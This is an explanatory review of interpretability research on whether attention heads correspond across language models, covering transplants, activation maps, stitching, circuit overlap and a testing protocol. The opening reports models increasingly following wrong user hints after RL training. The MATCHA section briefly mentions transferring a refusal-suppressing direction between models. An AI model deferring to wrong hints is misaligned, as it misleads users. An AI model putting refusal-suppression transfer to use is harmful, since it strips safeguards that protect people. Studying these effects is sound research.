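In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why language models follow bad hints. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question where B was wrong, and measured how much this raised the probability of B. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, two models with public training checkpoints, the hint had a larger effect after the final reinforcement learning stage of training than just before it.

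To find out whether a change in attention explained this, they ran the checkpoints from before and after that stage on the same prompts and recorded their attention patterns. They then ran each checkpoint again with the other's patterns in six middle layers, covering every head and every position. Everything else used the receiver's own weights. Their measure resembles the recovery ratio but starts from the unmodified receiver:

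$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor model}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose the hint raises the probability of B by 0.30 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.40 in the later one. If the increase in the earlier checkpoint becomes 0.37 when it uses the later one's patterns, $M$ is 0.7. $M$ measures how much of the difference between two models the transplant transfers, unlike the recovery ratio, which measures how well a donor preserves the receiver's behaviour.

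On new questions, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu (57 questions) and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo (54 questions). Patterns from the middle layers therefore accounted for most of the change in behaviour.

The first control failed in Tulu. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set of other layers. But two of the random sets included layer 17, which contains a head that carries much of the hint's effect to the output. These sets moved between 0.63 and 0.74 of the difference, about as much as the middle layers. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, excluding layer 17 and the other layers they had linked to the behaviour, and all of these moved less than 0.3. This makes it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have produced the result. However, the researchers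 had noticed the importance of layer 17 on the same questions, so the second control is weaker evidence than passing the first would have been.

Moving only the donor's value vectors, while the receiver kept its own attention patterns, transferred 0.33 to 0.38 of the difference between the models in Tulu and 0.21 to 0.28 in OLMo. What the heads read had therefore changed, as well as where they attended. The researchers also swapped patterns in only the three layers containing the heads that attend most to the letter of the suggested option. This moved the receiver about halfway towards the donor in OLMo, but away from the donor in Tulu. So layers containing heads with the same attention label had very different effects in OLMo and Tulu.

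The main swap covered 192 of Tulu's 1,024 heads at once, so it doesn't show whether any particular head is interchangeable with another. A more basic limit is that swapping patterns can't show whether heads with matching patterns have the same effect. Heads A and B from the first section have identical patterns and opposite effects, so exchanging their patterns would change nothing, and the recovery ratio would be a perfect 1.

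### Moving weights into an earlier checkpoint

Dahiya and Blondin copied the query, key, value and output weights of the head that suppresses the repeated name in a fully trained Pythia model into the early checkpoint that still gives the wrong name the higher logit. They left the rest of that checkpoint unchanged and did this for three model sizes. The table shows the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's.

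| Model | Early checkpoint | With the finished head | Finished model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% |

Copying one finished head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models. Copying eight randomly chosen finished heads closed −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap. The early head differed from the finished one in more than strength. In Pythia 160M, multiplying the early head's output by 16 still left the model choosing the correct name only 36% of the time.

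Dahiya and Blondin also inserted the finished head's output into the two smaller early models. This raised the margin by 0.58 in Pythia 160M and 0.75 in Pythia 410M, while transplanting the head's weights raised it by 1.60 and 2.58. The weights may have a larger effect because they can respond to the early model's own mistake, which a recorded output can't do, but the experiment didn't test this.

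Gupta and colleagues also copied weights, with the opposite result. They took the query and output weights of six heads involved in following hints from a pretrained Llama model and put them into a Tulu model fine-tuned from it. The share of prompts on which Tulu gave the suggested wrong answer rose only from 80% to 81–82%. Copying weights could change this behaviour, since copying all of the first 12 layers from the tuned model into the pretrained one raised the pretrained model's share from 21% to 90%. The six heads' query and output weights were interchangeable because the two models differed in other weights.

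### Why these results don't extend to unrelated models

In all these experiments, the donor and receiver are fine-tunes of one model or stages in the training of one model. Head 4 of layer 21 is therefore the same head in both, and both models mostly use the same directions in the residual stream for the same information. Independently trained models don't share head numbering or directions.

Moving a head's output from one model to another can fail even when the two models compute the same function. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and one model reads Mary's logit from the first coordinate, so a head that writes (1, 0) adds 1 to that logit. A second model is an exact copy with its residual stream rotated by 90 degrees, so it reads Mary's logit from the second coordinate and the corresponding head writes (0, 1). Moving the first head's output into the second model adds nothing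 to Mary's logit, and the recovery ratio is 0. If the rotation were 180 degrees, the ratio would be −1. A failed transplant between unrelated models therefore doesn't show whether their heads do the same job.

The shared history may matter from the start of training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment that patches an early layer's output from a partly trained model into the same model with its random starting weights. In one model, two of the three heads with the strongest prefix matching at the end of training already matched prefixes better once they received this input. This suggests that the starting weights partly determine which head learns which function.

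Dahiya and Blondin also found heads with similar effects in different positions in two GPT-2 small models trained independently. The head that most strongly supported the correct name by suppressing the repeated one was head 10 of layer 10 in one model and head 7 of layer 10 in the other. Averaging out that head's output lowered the margin by 1.93 in the first model and 1.51 in the second. They did not exchange the heads between the models.

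Attention patterns don't depend on the two models sharing directions, so a researcher could move a pattern between unrelated models that split text the same way. The researcher would still have to choose which head receives it, and, as heads A and B show, the result would reveal little about what the heads write. Moving a head's outputs or weights, by contrast, requires translating between the two models' residual streams.

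### Learning a translation

Researchers can learn such a translation by running both models on the same prompts and fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called MATCHA in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They tested it on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs.

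MATCHA has two parts. A layer map decides how much each source layer contributes to each target layer, and a feature map converts the result into the target model's directions. If $x^s_j$ is the source model's residual stream after layer $j$, the estimate for target layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{x}^{\,t}_{\ell} = f\left(\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, x^s_j\right)$$

where the weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ sum to one for each target layer and can change with the prompt. The function $f$ is the same for every layer and consists of a linear map followed by a small neural network. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the target model's real activations at the last token of each prompt.

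On held-out prompts, Sudakov and colleagues checked whether the real activation nearest to each estimate came from the same prompt. For models of comparable size, it did 83% of the time, compared with 73% when they paired layers by relative depth. The estimates for each target layer used several neighbouring source layers, and using only one made the results much worse, which is another reason not to match heads strictly by depth.

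The maps also allowed tools built for one model to be used on another. A hallucination detector trained on one model's activations scored between 0.66 and 0.69 on another model's activations after translation, where 0.5 is guessing. Sudakov and colleagues also used the maps to transfer a direction that suppresses refusals, which worked better than the other methods they tried.

MATCHA translates the state of whole layers and does not exchange heads between models. It also has no fixed translation for a single head's output. A linear map $T$ would provide one, because $T(x + h) = Tx + Th$, so a head's output $h$ becomes $Th$ whatever else is in the residual stream. MATCHA uses a small nonlinear neural network, so the translation of $h$ would depend on everything the other components had written to the residual stream.

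### How a translation can create the agreement

A learned translation can itself produce the effect that the test credits to the donor's head. For example, Mary's logit is 2 without either head A or head B, and head B lowers it to 1. A faithful translation of head A's output would raise it from 2 to 3, for a recovery ratio of (3 − 2)/(1 − 2) = −1. If a researcher instead fits the translation to turn A's outputs into B's, it can reverse the sign. The ratio is then 1, and two heads with opposite effects look interchangeable. Testing on new prompts would not expose the mistake, because reversing the sign works on those too.

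In GPT-2 small, the outputs of one head span at most 64 dimensions. A linear map can send 64 linearly independent vectors to any 64 targets, so a map fitted to 64 or fewer examples could match the outputs of two unrelated heads. Testing the map on new prompts would expose the mismatch.

This problem occurs in image models. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained layer, the stitch, and check whether the combination still performs well. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that they could stitch late layers of one small network into much earlier layers of another and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was finding representations that differed from those the receiving network expected but happened to give similar results.

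Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, confirmed that a stitch can work even when two networks use different information. They trained one network to recognise background colours in images with no digits, and another to recognise greyscale digits. After they trained a stitch on the colour images, the combined network classified them with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. The colour images contained no information about digits, so the two networks can't have been using the same information. They then replaced the first network with clusters of random noise, one for each class, and the stitch still worked.

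The stitch was a simple layer, so limiting a map's complexity isn't enough if the map is trained to get the right answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that ordinary stitching tests only whether the receiver can use the donor's representations, so it can miss differences in which inputs each network maps to the same internal state.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common way of testing whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers map the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables, swap those values between prompts, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The paper proves that, with no limit on the maps' complexity and under fairly mild assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found maps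 that scored 100% on the task with John and Mary for language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The proof doesn't apply if the maps must be linear, but that restriction assumes that models store information linearly.

These results suggest how to make an exchange between unrelated models more convincing. A researcher could fit a linear map between the whole residual streams of the two models on ordinary text, without using the task or the heads under test. The researcher would then keep the map fixed, use it to translate the donor head's output, and compute the recovery ratio on new prompts. The researcher should also use the same map to translate outputs from other heads in the donor's layer and from a donor with random weights. If those outputs restored the behaviour equally well, the recovery would be due to the map rather than the donor head.

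A limited search in December 2026 found no study that exchanged individual heads between language models trained from different starting weights. Sudakov and colleagues mention earlier, related work that used activation maps to transfer key-value caches (stored attention inputs) and circuits between models. The five GPT-2 small runs from Bali and colleagues would suit a first attempt because they have the same size and tokenizer, so the main remaining difficulty would be translating between their internal representations.

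## What would show that two heads play the same circuit role

Two heads can have matching effect vectors and still play different roles, because an effect vector doesn't record which components feed a head or which ones read its output.

Heads P and Q from the first section both promote "Mary" in "John and Mary reached the store, where John handed the keys to". P relies on an earlier head that marks the repeated name, and Q relies on the word "and". A third invented head, R, finds "Mary" the same way P does but changes the query of a later head instead of directly raising any name's logit. The later head then attends to "Mary" and copies it. All three heads put 0.9 of their attention on "Mary", and ablating any one of them lowers Mary's lead over John by 1.

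Path patching can distinguish heads that play different circuit roles. A researcher can measure how much of each head's contribution goes directly to the logits, and can also cut the link from the earlier head by replacing what it sends to P, Q or R with what it would send if neither name were repeated.

| Contribution to Mary's lead over John | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
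| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, with the link from the earlier head cut | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the link cut, P and R stop favouring Mary and attend to both names equally. Each of the three heads has a different set of links, so each plays a different role. Trained heads can also differ this way. The two induction mechanisms that Olsson and colleagues described produce the same attention pattern and copying but rely on different earlier heads.

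### Trott's five axes of correspondence

Trott proposes five ways in which a component of one model can correspond to a component of another, modelled on how neuroscientists compare cells between animals:

- **Functional:** both components meet the same functional definition. For example, disabling each one changes its model's behaviour in the same way.
- **Developmental:** they appear at similar points in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
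- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways. An induction head, for instance, works with an earlier previous-token head.
- **Configurational:** their weights occupy a similar region or form a similar geometric arrangement.

Trott thinks that only a match on the functional axis is strictly necessary to say that two circuits implement the same function, and that matches on the other axes add confidence. Showing that two heads play the same circuit role also requires a match on the relational axis, because P, Q and R would all pass a functional test based on ablation. There is evidence for induction heads on every axis except the configurational one, which Trott believes nobody has investigated for them.

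Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads. The Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters each come in nine versions, trained from different random seeds. Trott ran all 36 on sentences from ten English stories, at 16 points in training, and scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

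The highest score in each model began to climb around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. Trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached higher peaks.

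The heads' positions were less consistent. In the six-layer 14M models, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across all the models, there was some sign that attention to the preceding token peaked in the middle layers, and it was generally weaker in later layers.

The models agree on timing, but less precisely than the correlations suggest. Trott had few checkpoints near the climb, so models whose timing differed by a few hundred steps could look the same. The seeds were also trained on the same text in the same order, which may have set the timing. And because the score comes from whichever head scores highest at each checkpoint, it doesn't show that one head kept the behaviour throughout.

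The experiment didn't test the functional axis, which would take a causal intervention, as Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did intervene, but on heads with a different attention pattern. These heads attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "She liked the marinated lamb". Two heads in the same layer of Pythia-14M did this. When the researchers inserted a phrase such as "kind of" before the ambiguous word, one head still attended to the word that settled its meaning, while the other mostly attended to "of". Like P and Q, the two heads had attended to the same word for different reasons.

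The researchers then set the query and key weights of selected heads to zero, so that the content of the text no longer influenced where those heads attended. They measured the effect by checking how well the model's internal representations predicted human judgments of whether two uses of a word were related. The intact 14M model explained 15% of the variation in those judgments. Disabling the two heads lowered that figure by about 3 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer did.

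In Pythia-410M, disabling the six heads whose attention had stayed most similar on changed sentences reduced performance by only 0.1 points more than disabling matched controls, on average across layers. It made no clear difference in the best-performing layer. Stable attention under changes in wording was therefore a poor guide to a head's importance in the larger model, although other heads may have compensated for the six.

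### Weak and strong universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the clearest case of networks that share a method but not its parts. The small networks in the study were trained to combine elements of a group, a mathematical structure whose members can be combined in pairs. One such group, $S_5$, contains the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must name the single reordering that has the same result as doing both in turn.

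The algorithm they propose assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The network multiplies the two input matrices and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is the right answer.

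Adding hours on a clock is a simple case. The matrices are rotations, and the score for answer $c$ to $a+b$ is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/12)$, where $k$ is a whole number that can differ between networks. For 9 + 5, the right answer is 2 o'clock, which scores 2 whether $k$ is 1 or 5. But 3 o'clock scores 1.73 with $k=1$ and −1.73 with $k=5$. Two networks could use the same algorithm and always give the same answer but have very different effects on the other logits.

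Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, using four seeds for each, and another 50 networks without attention on $S_5$. They concluded that every network used this algorithm, but that the choice of matrices varied with the seed. Most of the 50 networks used two sets of matrices, typically the same two, while others used more. Networks also learned them in different orders.

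The paper presents this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form, in which models trained in similar ways would develop the same features and circuits.

Later studies disagreed about what the shared algorithm is. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same setup but concluded that the networks rely on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. It argued that most of the earlier evidence also fits this account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, gave a more detailed description that includes the main observations of both studies.

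To test it, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program for their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. The one for the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them, though the researchers note that their program may have been too pessimistic. Many of the networks without a good guarantee differed from the researchers' own explanation in ways they could identify. Yet all the networks they examined had the basic properties that the two earlier studies reported.

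Whether networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. The same is true of heads, since many more heads fit the description "copies an earlier name" than "copies the name that an earlier head has not marked as repeated".

Some of the variation between networks was also predictable. Two of the available sets of matrices for $S_5$ are the same size, but the networks learned one far more often. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common set and at least 100 for the rarer one.

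Attention heads can also vary between training runs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes six runs of a 51-million-parameter model that learned to recall a codeword mentioned earlier in a text. In one run, ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four others in that layer made no difference. In the other five runs, the paper's method selected heads from the last three layers instead.

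It is less clear how separate these circuits are. In one of the five runs, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Ablating the first-layer heads with the same numbers as the first run's selected heads lowered it to 25%. The paper treats these as heads that both runs share, but head numbers don't correspond across runs. The control heads also came only from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy as much. Elsewhere, the paper reports that ablating one run's heads in another has no effect, which contradicts this result.

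### Whether overlapping circuits share a mechanism

Researchers often compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number of distinct components across both. Two circuits of ten heads each that share five have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The index is easy to compute, but recent studies show that it can overstate or understate how similar two circuits are.

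Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the largest estimated effect, then kept those selected in at least half of a task's examples. With their main estimation method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap index of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of a tenth of the components.

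The overlap between circuits for different tasks did not mean that the tasks shared a specific mechanism. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was a sink. Circuits that two estimation methods found for the same task had an overlap index of only 0.23, lower than the index for circuits that one method found for different tasks.

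Finding a similar head in the circuits of two models is weak evidence that it plays the same role in both, because a head that every task needs will appear in every circuit. Li and Subramani found more task-specific circuits when they selected individual MLP neurons. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance by 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons, but few of those neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

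*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the opposite case, where circuits with different parts do the same thing. In its copying task, a model sees A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C, and must predict D. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. They defined each circuit by its edges, the connections from one component to another.

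In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits extracted for the same range of token frequencies had an average index of only 0.39, and circuits for different ranges had 0.37. Yet the circuits were largely interchangeable. Connections found only in the circuit for one kind of token improved accuracy on other kinds 81% to 97% as much as on their own kind. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

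The paper provides some evidence that heads with the induction pattern have similar connections across model sizes. Judged by their weights, these heads were more strongly connected to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers were. But the paper compares circuits within a model, so its results don't show that separately trained models share a mechanism.

The result may also depend on the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted circuits from pairs of versions of the same task and tested each circuit on the other version. All nine pairs of copying tasks worked in both directions, which agrees with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. For tasks that ask which object is in which box, only 28 of 101 pairs did. Over all four tasks, 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither.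 The typical overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for those that worked in one, so overlap could not distinguish them.

Rai and colleagues also showed that good performance doesn't prove that a circuit has a single mechanism. They scored circuits on a scale where 0 means doing no better than removing everything and 1 means matching the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit extracted from addition problems scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit extracted from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, but most of its connections came from the circuits for the separate tasks, so it was a combination of two mechanisms.

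### A protocol for testing a shared role

A researcher can combine the tests in this order, so that each step addresses an explanation that the earlier ones leave open.

| Step | Explanation it rules out | Result that counts against a shared role |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the heads by attention on one set of prompts | The heads attend to different things | The best match is no closer than a random head at the same depth, or it fails when the wording changes |
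| 2. Compare their effect vectors on another set | The heads attend alike but write different things | The vectors are opposed, or no more similar than those of unmatched heads |
| 3. Patch the links into and out of each head | The heads reach the same effect by different routes | Cutting a link removes one head's contribution but not the other's |
| 4. Exchange the heads | The earlier measures missed something that the receiving model needs | The donor head restores no more of the behaviour than other heads from its layer |
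| 5. Repeat over several training runs, with matched controls | The match is a coincidence, or many heads would pass | The role is missing from many runs, or the controls pass as often |

The first two steps apply the joint test described earlier to one pair of heads. Failing the first step mainly shows that the heads attend differently. To find pairs like the duplicate-token and induction heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, a researcher would also have to search by effect.

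Patching has to treat each connection separately. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components were kept, instead of only the selected ones. A test that leaves all of a head's connections in place therefore can't show which ones the head needs.

Testing every link of one head is manageable. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, a head in the seventh layer can receive information from 72 earlier heads, six MLPs and the embeddings through its queries, keys or values, which makes 237 links. It can send information to the queries, keys or values of 60 later heads, to six MLPs and to the logits, which makes 187 more.

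It is harder to decide whether two links correspond, because the components at their other ends need matching too. One way to avoid this is to change one fact about the prompt at a time, such as which name repeats or which name comes first, and see which changes affect the head through its links. P would respond to a change in which name repeats, and Q to a change in the order of the names.

Two heads can play the same role without having identical links. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Franco and colleagues, 2026) found that name movers can receive entirely different internal signals on different sentence templates and still copy the name. The researcher should therefore measure each head's links on two samples of prompts, and count a difference between models only if it is clearly larger than the difference between samples within the same model.

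**Exchanging the heads.** The exchange should include prompts on which the possible routes lead to different answers. P and Q are interchangeable on the original sentence, but if it opens with "Mary and John" instead, replacing P's output with Q's gives a recovery ratio of −1. Between separately trained models, a low ratio is weaker evidence against a shared role than a clear difference at the previous step, because a poor translation between the models may have lowered the ratio.

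A handful of training runs can't establish that a role is universal. If a role appears in all five of five runs, the true rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. That lower bound rises to 72% for nine out of nine runs and 94% for 50 out of 50. The nine seeds of each small Pythia model would be a convenient place to start, but they share their training data, so agreement between them might not extend to models trained on other text.

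The control heads should come from the same layers as the heads under test and go through every step of the same procedure. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also recommends ablating all the heads in those layers to show how much damage is possible. If ablating the four heads under test does nearly as much damage as ablating all of them, and ablating four random heads does almost none, the layer alone can't explain the result.

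The protocol should also include a pair of heads known to have different roles, such as a name mover and a copy-suppression head, to check that they fail the test. This matters because interventions can appear to support an explanation that is wrong. Wu and colleagues took the interventions that had supported the coset explanation and repeated them on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction.
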